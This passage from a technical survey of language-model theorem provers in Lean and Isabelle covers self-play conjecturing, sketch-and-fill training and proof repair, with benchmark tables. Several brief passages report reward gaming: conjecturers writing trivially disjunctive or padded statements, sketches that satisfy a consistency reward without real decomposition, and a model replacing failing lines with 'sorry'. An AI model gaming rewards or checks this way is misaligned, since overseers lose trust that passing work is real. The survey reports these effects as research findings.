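| DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning version | 51.6% | 54.9% | 18.2% | 22.0% |
| STP on LeanWorkbook only, 24 rounds | 57.2% | 61.1% | 18.0% | 23.1% |
| STP, final retraining without conjectures | 58.3% | – | 17.4% | – |
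| STP, full run | 61.2% | 65.0% | 19.5% | 23.9% |

The gain on miniF2F is large. With 128 attempts per problem, STP solved more problems than DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning version did with 102,400 (61.2% against 60.2%). On the more advanced ProofNet problems, with 3,200 attempts, STP's lead over the starting model is only 2.9 percentage points. On PutnamBench, STP solved 7 of 644 problems with 128 attempts and 8 with 3,200. The best earlier system had solved 6, so the lead is too small to show much improvement. Later provers have far surpassed all these scores.

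Part of the full run's gain on miniF2F could come from practicing on the validation problems and steering its conjectures toward them. The run on LeanWorkbook alone suggests that most of the gain has other sources, since that run scored 7 to 8 points higher than the starting model on miniF2F. It was also only half as long as the full run, which may explain some of the gap between the two runs.

### What the conjectures contributed

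For the fourth row of the table, Dong and Ma left all proofs of conjectures out of the final retraining and kept the proofs of dataset statements. With 128 attempts, the score fell by 2.9 points on miniF2F and 2.1 points on ProofNet, so the proofs of conjectures are themselves useful training data. The conjectures probably helped more than these drops suggest, because the model had found many of the remaining proofs only after training on conjectures.

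Dong and Ma ran the method a second time, in Isabelle, to test whether it keeps working over a longer run and from a weaker starting model. They started with Llemma-7b, a general mathematical model, and generated about 300 million proofs over 58 rounds. They used DeepSeek-V2.5 to translate the LeanWorkbook statements from Lean into Isabelle, and discarded any conjecture that Isabelle could show was equivalent to its seed.

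At several points in this run, they took a copy of the model and continued its training with expert iteration. From each starting point they plotted, STP proved new LeanWorkbook statements faster than expert iteration did, probably because it found proofs for more problems. The model proved at least 47% of its conjectures during training. In the round where only 131 attempts at the unproved statements succeeded, that rate would give about 37,000 proved conjectures, assuming there were as many conjectures as unproved statements.

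### Conjectures that are hard for the wrong reason

More provable problems help only if their proofs teach something, and a statement can have a low pass rate without involving any difficult mathematics. A sample output in the appendix of Dong and Ma's paper concerns positive numbers a, b and c that add up to 1. It claims that

a/a² + b/b² + c/c² ≥ 3/4

and also that

1/(a + b + c)² + 1/(b + c + a)² + 1/(c + a + b)² ≥ 3/4

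The first sum is 1/a + 1/b + 1/c, which is never below 9. Every denominator in the second sum is 1, so it equals 3. Both inequalities are true by a wide margin, and they are easy despite their complicated notation. The elegance filter is meant to remove such statements, but it only compares lengths.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, studied what happens in longer runs. Dong and Ma were both on the team. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), differs from STP in what the conjecturer receives. In STP it gets a statement that the model has already proved, while in SGS it gets an unsolved problem and has to write a simpler one that would help to solve it. A third copy of the model, the *Guide*, then scores the result. It rates relevance to the unsolved problem from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and whether the problem has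 unnecessary assumptions (1 if so, 0 if not). The score is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

with a minimum of 0, and it is always 0 if the complexity is 3 or 4. A directly useful lemma with a relevance of 4, a simple conclusion and no unnecessary assumptions therefore scores 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. If s is the share of the prover's attempts that succeed, the conjecturer's reward is this score times (1 − s). The reward is 0 if no attempt succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30%.

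The team ran SGS for about 200 rounds on 3,323 translated problems, starting from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. When they removed the Guide, the conjecturer produced many more problems that the prover could solve, but the prover solved fewer of the original ones. More than 80% of the generated problems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with less than 10% of the original problems, and the average conclusion became nearly ten times as long. Proving such a statement requires proving only one of the alternatives, so the prover can fail often because it picks the wrong one, which lowers the pass rate without making the mathematics deeper.

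Bailey and colleagues tried two other variants. A conjecturer that received no unsolved problem, and whose reward depended only on difficulty, gave no improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning. An untrained conjecturer, which is how AlphaProof generates practice problems at test time, gave better results than ordinary reinforcement learning but worse results than either trained conjecturer that received an unsolved problem. The prover soon learned to solve the kinds of problems the untrained conjecturer could write, and then had little more to learn from them.

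The Guide's measured benefit is modest. The team fitted curves to the results and estimated that SGS would eventually solve 67.1% of the problems, compared with 65.5% without the Guide. This 1.6-point difference isn't much larger than the fit's estimated uncertainty of 1.1 points. SGS also solved more of the problems than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter prover, but that model had four attempts at each problem, while SGS trained on the problems and had on the order of a thousand attempts at each.

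When the team ran STP's code on the same problems, STP led at first, but SGS overtook it after about a million generated attempts. This suggests that STP's safeguards are not enough for long runs. But the two methods also train the prover differently, which could also explain the gap, so the result doesn't show that STP's conjectures collapsed in the same way.

The Guide also relies on human judgment, because the team wrote its instructions by reading generated problems and adding rules against the flaws they saw. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) instead have a program search for a measure of how interesting a mathematical concept is.

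### Unstable training

The conjectures change from round to round, so the prover's training data does too. Dong and Ma periodically retrain from the original model, which seems to have kept this under control for 48 and 58 rounds, but makes the method somewhat more complicated than a loop that runs continuously.

The prover can also become too predictable. Bailey and colleagues tried training the prover in SGS with CISPO, a method related to GRPO. The prover's outputs soon lost nearly all their variety, so it tended to solve a given problem either every time or never. The conjecturer gets no reward in either case, so the conjecturer stopped learning, and SGS did no better than CISPO alone. The team avoided this by training the prover only on correct proofs of problems it had solved in at most half of its attempts, which is close to STP's rule.

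### Dependence on the seeds

Dong and Ma want an algorithm that can keep improving without new data, but STP still depends on its dataset because every seed is a dataset statement. A conjecture never becomes a seed, even after the model has proved it, so the conjecturer can't build one conjecture on another over several rounds. It can only learn to move further from a seed. If the dataset consists of contest problems, most conjectures will probably resemble them.

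One response is to use better seeds. Onda, Kasaura and colleagues (2025), in *LeanConjecturer*, had OpenAI's o3 model write variations on the theorems in 40 Mathlib files, which cover more advanced mathematics than contests do. The model wrote only the statements, and a program copied the necessary definitions from the file, which avoided many errors. New conjectures went back into the prompt for up to 15 rounds, so later ones could build on earlier ones. The results were as follows:

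| Stage | Conjectures |
|---|---|
| Generated | 12,289 |
| Accepted by Lean as well-formed | 10,950 |
| Not already in Mathlib or among earlier conjectures | 4,130 |
| Not provable by the tactic `aesop` | 3,776 |

The last group can include false statements, since `aesop` fails on those as well. Among the conjectures that a prover later proved is a fact about topological spaces: the closure of a pre-open set is semi-open. (A set is *pre-open* if it lies inside the interior of its closure, and *semi-open* if it lies inside the closure of its interior.)

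Onda and colleagues then trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B with GRPO on 192 conjectures about interiors and closures, later adding 121 about semi-open sets. With 128 attempts at each of the 192 problems, the number of correct proofs rose from 2,285 to 5,307, but the number of solved problems rose only from 47 to 50. The model solved 9 of 14 related problems outside the training set both before and after training. Training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. This may be partly because the conjecturer didn't adapt to the prover, but the experiment is too small to tell.

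Another response is to do without human problems altogether. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a system that starts with only the axioms of a subject and a small model with random weights and no training in mathematics or language. At each point in a conjecture, a program lists the symbols that could come next in a well-formed statement, and the model chooses one. This guarantees that even the untrained model writes meaningful statements, though most are false or too hard to prove.

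Minimo also learns from failed searches. An early conjecture might be the false statement 2 + 1 = 0. While searching for a proof, the program may derive 2 + 1 = 3. It then treats this result as if it had been the goal, which gives the conjecturer a true statement and the prover a proof. One search can produce hundreds of such examples. In runs without this technique, the model ended up proposing only easy conjectures.

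Poesia and colleagues ran five rounds each in propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. They tested the logic model on 35 theorems from a logic textbook and the arithmetic model on 10 levels of a game that teaches Lean. The success rate rose on both tests, although the models had trained only on their own conjectures. Only the final arithmetic model could prove from the axioms that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which takes an induction on m.

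So self-play can start without human problems, at least on a small scale. But Poesia and colleagues report that Minimo mostly made its conjectures harder by making them longer and more complicated. They say this is because the system can't add proved theorems to its library. A mathematician can state a deep result briefly by relying on earlier definitions and theorems, whereas Minimo has to start every proof from the axioms.

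### When the number of provable theorems grows exponentially

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, ask under what conditions self-play keeps expanding what a prover can prove. They model mathematics as a graph whose points are theorems and whose edges connect similar theorems. Two theorems count as similar only if, for every prover under consideration, the chances of proving each differ by at most p/2, where p is the success rate that training achieves on theorems with known proofs.

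In their simplified version of self-play, the prover trains on theorems with known proofs until its success rate is at least p on all but a small fraction ε of them. The conjecturer then moves from each theorem to a randomly chosen neighbor. If the prover's success rate on the original theorem was at least p, it is at least p/2 on the neighbor, so a few attempts should produce a proof. The neighbors become the training set for the next round.

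The main assumption is that the graph is well connected. For any finite set A of theorems, add up the number of edges at each theorem in A. There must be a constant κ such that

(number of edges leading out of A) ≥ (total number of edges at the theorems in A) / κ

Then, with high probability, the number of theorems that the prover can prove with a success rate of at least p after t rounds is at least

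C · ((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2t)

where C doesn't depend on t. This grows exponentially if ε is smaller than 1/(2κ²).

The guaranteed growth depends heavily on κ. If κ = 2, then 1/(2κ²) = 1/8, and with ε = 5% the bound grows by a factor of (0.95/0.875)² ≈ 1.18 per round, doubling about every four rounds. If κ = 10, training has to succeed on more than 99.5% of the theorems for the bound to grow at all. Even with ε = 0.1%, the bound takes about 86 rounds to double, which is more rounds than either STP run lasted.

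Whether the assumption holds depends on the shape of the graph. In an infinite tree where every theorem has three neighbors, at least a third of the edges at any finite set lead out of it, so κ = 3 works. In an infinite line, a block of n consecutive theorems has only two edges leading out, however large n is, so no value of κ works. Starting from one theorem on the line, self-play can reach at most 2t + 1 theorems in t rounds, so the number of theorems it reaches doesn't grow exponentially.

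Chen and Li's concrete example does not satisfy this assumption. The task in each problem is to find a number a for which gᵃ equals a given element h of a finite group. Multiplying h by g changes the answer from a to a + 1, so the problems form a ring in which each has two neighbors. The example illustrates their other assumptions well, but it also shows how easily a natural family of problems can be badly connected.

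Real mathematics may well consist of clusters with few edges between them. The drift toward algebra in the early STP experiments is consistent with this, although it could also be a tendency of the model. Chen and Li report no experiments, so κ is unknown for any real collection of theorems. Their theorem also doesn't predict exponential growth for STP, because it assumes that each round starts from the previous round's conjectures, while STP always takes its seeds from the dataset.

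Counting theorems is a weak measure of progress, because a prover can prove infinitely many theorems like 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 1 = 3 and be able to prove little else. Chen and Li therefore propose counting all the theorems within a few steps of those already proved. By this measure, proving a few theorems in each of several clusters is better than proving many in one.

Chen and Li also design a conjecturer for this goal. For each neighbor of a theorem, it computes where a short random walk from that neighbor would end, and it favors a mix of neighbors whose walks end in different places. Suppose every theorem has edges to the 999 others in its cluster and to 5 theorems in other clusters. A conjecturer that picks neighbors at random leaves the cluster with probability 5/1,004, or about once in 200 steps. Walks from the 999 neighbors inside the cluster end in nearly the same places, so the improved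 conjecturer counts them roughly as one option out of six and leaves the cluster about five times in six. They prove this for a special class of graphs with equal-sized clusters and conjecture that it holds more widely.

STP's reweighting has a similar purpose but uses the unproved statements to identify missing topics. In both STP and Chen and Li's framework, every conjecture starts from a single theorem, so neither covers the common method of combining old theorems to find new ones. For example, someone who knows that X implies Y and that Y implies Z can conjecture that X implies Z.

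## Training one model to write the sketch and fill it in

STP invents its practice problems. Practice problems can also come from breaking a hard theorem into subgoals, since each subgoal is itself a formal statement and usually an easier one. DSP split theorems this way in 2022 but did not train a model on the results. In 2024, the position paper *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* still described decomposing realistic goals, and sometimes even single steps of an informal proof, as a significant challenge for language models.

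In April 2025, *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) used the outline-and-fill procedure to generate training data. The resulting model writes an informal plan, a sketch and a complete Lean proof in one piece of text, whereas DSP needed a separate program to fill the gaps in the sketch.

### How a sketch becomes a training example

The data came from two models. DeepSeek-V3 is a general-purpose model with 671 billion parameters, and the other was a 7-billion-parameter prover that specialized in Lean. They handled each problem as follows:

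1. DeepSeek-V3 receives a formal statement, thinks about the problem in ordinary language and breaks the proof into steps.
2. It writes those steps in Lean as a series of `have` claims, each with `sorry` in place of its proof.
3. The 7B prover tries to prove each claim separately.
4. If it closes every gap, a program joins the pieces into a complete proof of the original theorem.
5. If the 7B prover had also failed to prove the theorem whole, the problem becomes a training example. It consists of DeepSeek-V3's reasoning followed by the finished proof.

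DeepSeek-V3 writes only the outline because general-purpose models of the time were bad at writing complete Lean proofs. The small prover fills the gaps because that takes many attempts, which would take a lot of compute with a model 100 times larger.

Proving the gaps separately also takes far fewer attempts. The five-step proof with a 10% chance of success at each step takes 100,000 attempts on average to write whole. If Lean checks the steps separately, each step takes only about ten short attempts, or about 50 in all.

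A problem was kept only if every gap closed and the prover had failed on the whole theorem. The first condition ensures that the plan led to a proof Lean accepted, and the second excludes problems that are too easy to need a plan. Only hundreds of problems met both conditions. Ren and colleagues used them as a *cold start*, a small set of worked examples for fine-tuning a model before reinforcement learning.

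### One subgoal, two practice statements

The subgoals are useful even when the original theorem stays unproved, because the prover can practice on them. Take the sketch for 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 from the discussion of DSP. Its third subgoal is that 28a² − 10a + 25/28 is never negative. Ren and colleagues' method turns such a subgoal into two theorems, one without the earlier subgoals and one with them:

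```
theorem c3_alone (a : ℝ) :
    0 ≤ 28 * a ^ 2 - 10 * a + 25 / 28 := by
  sorry

theorem c3_with_premises (a : ℝ)
    (c1 : (a - 5 / 28) ^ 2
        = a ^ 2 - 10 / 28 * a + (5 / 28) ^ 2)
    (c2 : 0 ≤ a ^ 2 - 10 / 28 * a + (5 / 28) ^ 2) :
    0 ≤ 28 * a ^ 2 - 10 * a + 25 / 28 := by
  sorry
```

The two theorems come from the same subgoal but differ in difficulty. The second is easy because multiplying `c2` by 28 gives the conclusion, and `linarith` does this without help. The first is harder because the prover has to find the right square itself. It could, for example, give `linarith` the hint that (a − 5/28)² is never negative.

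To complete a sketch, the 7B prover gets the version with premises, since it only has to prove one step at a time. Both versions go into the pool of practice problems. Like STP's conjectures, they give the prover more problems that it has a chance of solving.

If DeepSeek-V3 writes a contradictory subgoal, every later subgoal that uses it as a premise follows from it, so the prover can solve those practice problems without doing any mathematics. This can't make a finished proof wrong, because a finished proof must also prove the contradictory subgoal, which cannot be proved.

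A language model can also make mistakes when it extracts the subgoals. *DreamProver* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model to turn each `sorry` in a sketch into a separate theorem, with the earlier subgoals as context. Most of the prompt consists of prohibitions against changing any conclusion, adding definitions, using a name twice or starting to prove things.

### Three stages of training

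Training began with expert iteration, in which the prover wrote only Lean code, with no reasoning before it. This kept each round short, because short outputs are quick to generate and check. The loop was much the same as in earlier DeepSeek provers, but the team added more practice problems. Some came from a larger supply of translated statements and open datasets, including the data that Dong and Ma had published from STP. Others were the subgoals, which the team used mainly to reach the harder miniF2F validation problems.

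Next, the team fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base, which is DeepSeek-V3 before its training as an assistant. It was trained on the bare Lean proofs from the first stage and on the cold-start examples, which include reasoning. Each kind of example has its own prompt, so the same model can write proofs with or without reasoning. The cold start matters because reinforcement learning can only reinforce behavior that the model already shows occasionally, and a model that has never planned a Lean proof in words is unlikely to start by chance.

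The last stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO and the usual all-or-nothing reward. In each round, the model made 32 attempts at each of 256 problems, with up to 32,768 tokens per attempt. The team chose problems that were hard but solvable for the fine-tuned model, so that the attempts at each problem would tend to include both successes and failures.

During this stage, the finished proofs often had a different structure from the plans preceding them. Ren and colleagues therefore added a *consistency reward* in the early steps of training, which penalized proofs that left out any of the planned `have` claims. Without it, the model could learn to write a plan and then not follow it, making the plan useless on long problems. They don't explain why the reward applied only early on, but one plausible reason is that a better proof sometimes departs from its plan, and a permanent penalty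 would discourage such proofs.

The team also made a 7B version by training a smaller model on proofs that the large one had written during reinforcement learning. They then trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning too.

### A plan and its proof

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* includes a full output for a problem from the 1992 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to prove that if p, q and r are integers with 1 < p < q < r, and (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) divides pqr − 1, then (p, q, r) is either (2, 4, 8) or (3, 5, 15).

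The plan has a good idea. Let k be the quotient. Then k is smaller than

pqr / ((p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1)) = (1 + 1/(p − 1)) (1 + 1/(q − 1)) (1 + 1/(r − 1))

Since p ≥ 2, q ≥ 3 and r ≥ 4, the right-hand side is at most 2 · 3/2 · 4/3 = 4. So k is 1, 2 or 3, and the plan covers each case in turn.

The details are much less reliable. For k = 1 the plan relies on the claim that pq + pr + qr is at least 4p + 4q + 4r, which is false for (2, 3, 4), where the two sides are 26 and 36. This does no harm because the Lean proof handles k = 1 differently. For k = 3 the plan first reaches the wrong conclusion that there is no solution with p = 2, then corrects the equation and finds (2, 4, 8). Written reasoning probably helps partly because the model can correct mistakes like this before writing any Lean.

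The sketch between the plan and the proof has four subgoals: p ≥ 2, q ≥ 3, r ≥ 4, and the conclusion of the theorem. The fourth subgoal is the original problem with three easy facts added, and the sketch omits the bound on k and the three cases. The final proof contains all four claims, as the consistency reward requires, but all the difficult steps are in the proof of the fourth. So a model can satisfy that reward with a sketch that hardly splits the problem.

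### Results on miniF2F

The table shows the share of miniF2F test problems solved with different numbers of attempts, and the average length of one attempt.

| Model | 1 | 32 | 1,024 | 8,192 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Lean only | 55.5% | 68.0% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 443 |
| 7B, with reasoning | 58.6% | 75.6% | 79.9% | 82.0% | 4,489 |
| 671B, Lean only | 59.5% | 73.8% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 762 |
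| 671B, with reasoning | 61.9% | 82.4% | 86.6% | 88.9% | 6,752 |

These were the best published results in April 2025, though the larger prover from Leang's team has since done slightly better with only 32 attempts.

Written reasoning made the large model's outputs about nine times as long. With a single attempt, it raised the share of problems solved by only 2.4 percentage points, and nine attempts without reasoning would probably have solved more problems with the same number of tokens. With many attempts, reasoning was the better use of tokens. The model solved 82.4% of problems in 32 attempts with reasoning, writing about 216,000 tokens per problem. Without reasoning, it solved 78.3% in 8,192 attempts and wrote about 6.2 million tokens per problem, 29 times as many. Extra attempts seem to help more when each one can start from a different plan.

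The remaining failures were concentrated in the hardest problems. With 8,192 attempts, the large model solved 128 of the 130 problems from the MATH dataset but only 10 of the 20 from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Reasoning also helped on university-level problems. With 1,024 attempts, it raised the large model's score on the ProofNet test problems from 31.2% to 37.1%, and the number of PutnamBench problems solved from 16 to 49 out of 658. The PutnamBench counts exclude 13 disputed proofs by the smaller model.

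### Which parts of the recipe were tested

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* compares the two styles in the same model, which is the closest the paper comes to a controlled experiment. But the reinforcement learning stage trained only the reasoning style, so part of the difference may come from that extra training rather than from thinking before writing Lean.

Ren and colleagues say that the consistency reward improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems, but they give no figures. They also don't compare the full recipe with one that lacks the cold start, or with ordinary expert iteration without subgoals, and they don't test whether both versions of each subgoal are necessary. The scores show that the whole recipe worked using a very large model, but not which parts were responsible.

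During training, the two-model procedure, which paired DeepSeek-V3 with the 7B prover, solved 220 of the 244 miniF2F validation problems, or 90.2%. The final 671B model then made 8,192 attempts at each of the other 24 and solved two. Ren and colleagues reasonably see the two-model result as evidence that a general-purpose model can support formal proving well. But the 90.2% isn't comparable with the test scores, because the validation problems were part of the training material and the system worked on them over many rounds. It is also unclear how much the team gained by merging the two roles into one model, since there is no score for the two-model procedure on the test problems.

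### Kimina-Prover: the proof first, the reasoning afterward

Wang, Unsal and colleagues (2025), in *Kimina-Prover Preview*, started with finished formal proofs, whereas DeepSeek's cold-start examples were built from a plan first. They collected these proofs along with informal proofs of the same theorems, then had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write reasoning that could have led to each formal proof. They used the resulting examples, about 20,000 in all, to fine-tune Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters.

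This method can produce more examples because any finished proof can become one, whereas DeepSeek's procedure needs a hard theorem, a good sketch and a prover that closes every gap. But Claude has already seen the proof when it writes the reasoning. Its reasoning about 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 could introduce the number 5/28 without any hint of how to find it, and a model trained on such text may learn to present a trick without learning to look for one. DeepSeek-V3 had to find its plans without seeing a formal proof. The thoughts GPT-4 wrote for Lean-STaR have the same weakness as Kimina-Prover's reasoning, but they still helped.

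Kimina-Prover's reasoning mixes ordinary language with snippets of Lean. During reinforcement learning, *Kimina-Prover Preview* requires at least 60% overlap between these snippets and the final proof. Like DeepSeek's consistency reward, this requirement keeps the proof consistent with the reasoning.

Each round of Kimina-Prover's reinforcement learning used 1,000 problems with 8 attempts at each, for a total of 8,000 attempts. DeepSeek's rounds had about the same number of attempts, 8,192, but used only 256 problems with 32 attempts at each. If a model proves each problem in 5% of its attempts, a group of 32 attempts has an 81% chance of containing at least one success, while a group of 8 has a 34% chance. The model is therefore more likely to learn from any one hard problem in DeepSeek's setup. But Kimina-Prover's setup would produce a success on about 340 of its 1,000 problems per round,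 compared with about 206 of DeepSeek's 256, so its model would learn from more problems.

Kimina-Prover solved 68.9% of the miniF2F test problems with 32 attempts and 80.7% with 8,192. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did better at both, but it was about nine times larger and had different training data, so the comparison is weak evidence about which way of writing the reasoning is better. Kimina-Prover's successor, *Kimina-Prover-72B*, used the same 72B base model and solved 84.0% with 32 attempts, according to its model card, slightly more than DeepSeek's large model. Wang and colleagues found that larger Kimina models clearly did better, and DeepSeek's large model solved 6.9 percentage points more than its small one with 8,192 attempts.

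### Rewarding useful lemmas

DeepSeek-Prover-V2's main reward depends on the whole proof, so an attempt that proves only four of five subgoals earns nothing. Dong, Mahankali and Ma had already tried rewarding the model for parts of a proof in *Formal Theorem Proving by Rewarding LLMs to Decompose Proofs Hierarchically* (2024). Dong and Ma later created STP.

Their system, ProD-RL, works in Isabelle. While writing a proof, the model can propose a lemma by putting its statement between two special markers, and then use the lemma as if it were proved. Afterward it tries to prove each lemma, possibly with further lemmas, so the proof forms a tree. A proof is *locally correct* if Isabelle accepts it when the lemmas are taken for granted, and *globally correct* if the lemmas have proofs too.

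In one example, the theorem describes how the size of a set A changes when an element x is added. The model proposed one lemma for when x is already in A, so the size stays the same, and another for when x is new, so the size goes up by 1. Given both lemmas, Isabelle's simplifier proved the theorem in one line.

A lemma with a complete proof earns a reward of 1 even if the theorem that prompted it remains unproved. The model could therefore earn rewards by proposing worthless lemmas, so ProD-RL uses two filters. It discards any proof that proposes a lemma from which the theorem follows directly, such as a copy of the theorem. It also removes any lemma that the proof doesn't need. A sketch like the one for the 1992 Olympiad problem would fail the first filter, because its last subgoal is the conclusion of the theorem.

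Locally correct proofs count in training even when their lemmas are still uncertain. The weight of such a proof is

w = γʰ · V(l₁) · … · V(lₖ)

Here h is the length of the proof, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives shorter proofs more weight, and V(l) is a second model's estimate of the chance that the prover can prove lemma l. If a proof relies on two lemmas with estimated chances of 80% and 50%, its weight is 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.4 before the length penalty. Ordinary expert iteration would give it a weight of 1 or 0, depending on whether the prover had proved both lemmas in that round.

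Dong and colleagues tested on theorems from the Archive of Formal Proofs and hid the lemmas that people had written to help prove them. This makes the task more realistic, because such lemmas show how to split the proof. In a preliminary comparison, removing them lowered a model's success rate with four attempts from 39.7% to 35.7%. The table below gives the main results, with 16 attempts per theorem. Its second column covers theorems from archive entries dated after the base model's training data ends.

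| Model | Main test set | Newer entries |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no lemma proposals | 43.4% | 39.4% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 42.4% | 37.7% |
| Fine-tuned to propose lemmas | 40.8% | 36.5% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning (ProD-RL) | 45.5% | 39.5% |

Dong and colleagues emphasize the gain from 40.8% to 45.5%, but learning to propose lemmas had first made the model worse, probably because correct lemmas are hard to come up with. Compared with the best model that proposes no lemmas, ProD-RL scored 2.1 points higher on the main test set and 0.1 points higher on the newer entries, where 0.1 points is about two theorems out of 2,000. Most of the improvement was on theorems whose human proofs have a fairly shallow tree of lemmas. This 7B model still could not prove the theorems that should benefit most from decomposition.

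The more convincing result is that reinforcement learning raised the scores with lemmas but slightly lowered them without. ProD-RL had more to learn from, since 37.7% of the lemmas it proved during training were not in the dataset, though some of these only reworded existing ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Proof Generation in Lean 4* reports a similar pattern in Lean. After reinforcement learning on whole proofs had stopped improving a model, proving theorems through lemmas helped it improve further, partly because the generated lemmas served as new training data.

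*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* divides credit more finely, among individual tactics. Lean marks the sound tactics in each attempt and the first one that fails, and training uses these marks along with the final verdict, so it can take into account where a failed attempt went wrong. But a tactic can be sound and still achieve nothing. A sample proof in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* has several lines stating that some number, such as cos(2π/7), equals itself. Lean accepts these lines, so a reward for sound tactics alone would favor padding. ProD-RL's second filter is meant to remove such padding.

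### Models from 2026

Later systems kept the basic idea and changed how the model gets feedback. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) treats sketching and proving as separate tasks for one model. In the first task, the model writes an informal proof and a Lean sketch with helper lemmas. In the second, it is given the sketch and must write a complete proof. The prompt forbids using `sorry` or changing the original theorem, since both are easy ways to appear to succeed. It also requires the model to check its proof with a Lean tool before submitting it, whereas DeepSeek-Prover-V2 wrote each attempt from start to finish without feedback from Lean.

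*Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) applies the approach to proving that programs are correct. It trains one 8-billion-parameter model both to break a goal into subgoals and to complete the proofs. The score used to rate each decomposition is also the training reward, so the model gets feedback on the sketch itself. DeepSeek's consistency reward, by contrast, only compares the finished proof with the sketch, so a bad sketch can pass.

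*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) keeps the two roles separate. A reasoning model writes the sketch and a prover works on the gaps, much like the procedure that produced DeepSeek's cold-start data. This lets a team replace either model when a better one comes out.

Training a special model may also be unnecessary. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes several systems that give a general-purpose model access to Lean and to search tools without further training. One of them, Numina-Lean-Agent, is Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with a set of Lean tools. According to this overview, such systems compete with specialized provers on the standard benchmarks. Ren and colleagues used a separate prover because DeepSeek-V3 could outline a proof but not finish it in Lean. Newer general-purpose models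 are much less limited in this way.

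## Repairing failed proofs and splitting hard ones into lemmas

Lean rejects a proof if even one line is wrong. But a failed attempt often contains most of a correct proof, and Lean's error messages show where it goes wrong. Many provers since 2025 therefore let the model read the messages and try again. If the proof still fails, some provers split the theorem into lemmas and work on each one separately. Repairs are also useful training data, because a failed proof followed by a corrected one shows a model how to fix a mistake.

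### One repair, step by step

Suppose a model has to prove that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1, the inequality from the discussion of DSP, and makes this attempt:

```
theorem square_example (a : ℝ) :
    10 * a ≤ 28 * a ^ 2 + 1 := by
  have h : 0 ≤ (a - 1 / 5) ^ 2 := sq_nonneg (a - 1 / 5)
  linarith
```

The idea is sound. Expanding 25(a − 1/5)² gives 25a² − 10a + 1, so 10a is at most 25a² + 1, which is at most 28a² + 1. Lean still rejects the last line, with a message like this:

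```
linarith failed to find a contradiction
a : ℝ
h : 0 ≤ (a - 1 / 5) ^ 2
h' : 10 * a > 28 * a ^ 2 + 1
⊢ False
```

`linarith` assumed the opposite of the goal, shown here as `h'`, and looked for a contradiction. It treats a² as a separate unknown and doesn't use the fact that squares are never negative, so it can't rule out a = −2.5 with a² = −1, which satisfies both `h` and `h'`. The message lists the facts `linarith` had, but the model has to work out that a² ≥ 0 is missing.

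In the next round, the prompt contains the theorem, the failed proof and the message. The model changes only the last line:

```
  linarith [sq_nonneg a]
```

Lean checks the whole file again and finds no errors. The repair can now become a training example in which the model is given the failed proof and the error message and has to write the corrected proof.

A model can remove an error without making progress on the proof. In an example from *OProver*, a model working on a 1963 Putnam problem got a type error when it tried to derive a contradiction from nothing. It then replaced the faulty lines with `sorry`. The paper counts the result as a scaffold for later rounds, although it no longer contains any mathematics.

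### Goedel-Prover-V2 and self-correction

In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained two models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, to write and correct proofs. They started from Qwen3, a family of general-purpose models, and fine-tuned it on proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2. To get examples of corrections, they had DeepSeek's large model and their own early models revise failed proofs. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, half of the inputs were theorems alone and half were failed proofs with Lean's messages. For this stage, the team used only problems that the model solved in some, but at most 75%, of its attempts.

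Much of the work went into making new problems of suitable difficulty, which the team calls *scaffolded data synthesis*. The team made some of these problems from failed proofs, using Lean's `extract_goal` tactic to turn an unsolved goal and its assumptions into a separate theorem. In the example above, the new theorem would assume that (a − 1/5)² is never negative and conclude that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1. A bad attempt can leave a false goal, so the team also added the negation of each extracted theorem.

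The other source was Qwen3-32B, which first solved a problem in ordinary language. If the prover had failed on that problem, Qwen3 wrote simpler ones based on the main steps of its solution. If the prover had succeeded, Qwen3 wrote harder variants, for example by replacing a variable with a more complicated expression or moving from real to complex numbers. A translation model put each new problem into Lean, and language models voted on whether the translation was faithful, whether the statement was true and whether it was too easy. The team discarded a problem as too easy only if all four votes agreed, to avoid losing valuable hard problems. If the models voted that a statement was false, the team added its negation to the training set.

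Late in training, pass@1 kept rising while pass@32 fell, the same narrowing that He and colleagues had found with GRPO. Lin and colleagues countered it by averaging two checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's parameters. If θ₀ stands for the parameters of the base model and θ₁ for those of the trained model, the combined model has the parameters

(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.7, a parameter that training had moved from 2 to 3 would end up at 2.7. Giving the base model more weight lowered pass@1, but pass@32 was highest somewhere in between. The team averaged after the later fine-tuning stages and again after reinforcement learning.

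The table shows how the 32-billion-parameter model did on the miniF2F test problems. In self-correction mode, it could revise each failed attempt up to twice.

| Attempts per problem | 32 | 64 | 128 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without correction | 88.1% | 89.8% | 90.5% | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| With self-correction | 90.4% | 91.4% | 91.9% | 92.6% | – |

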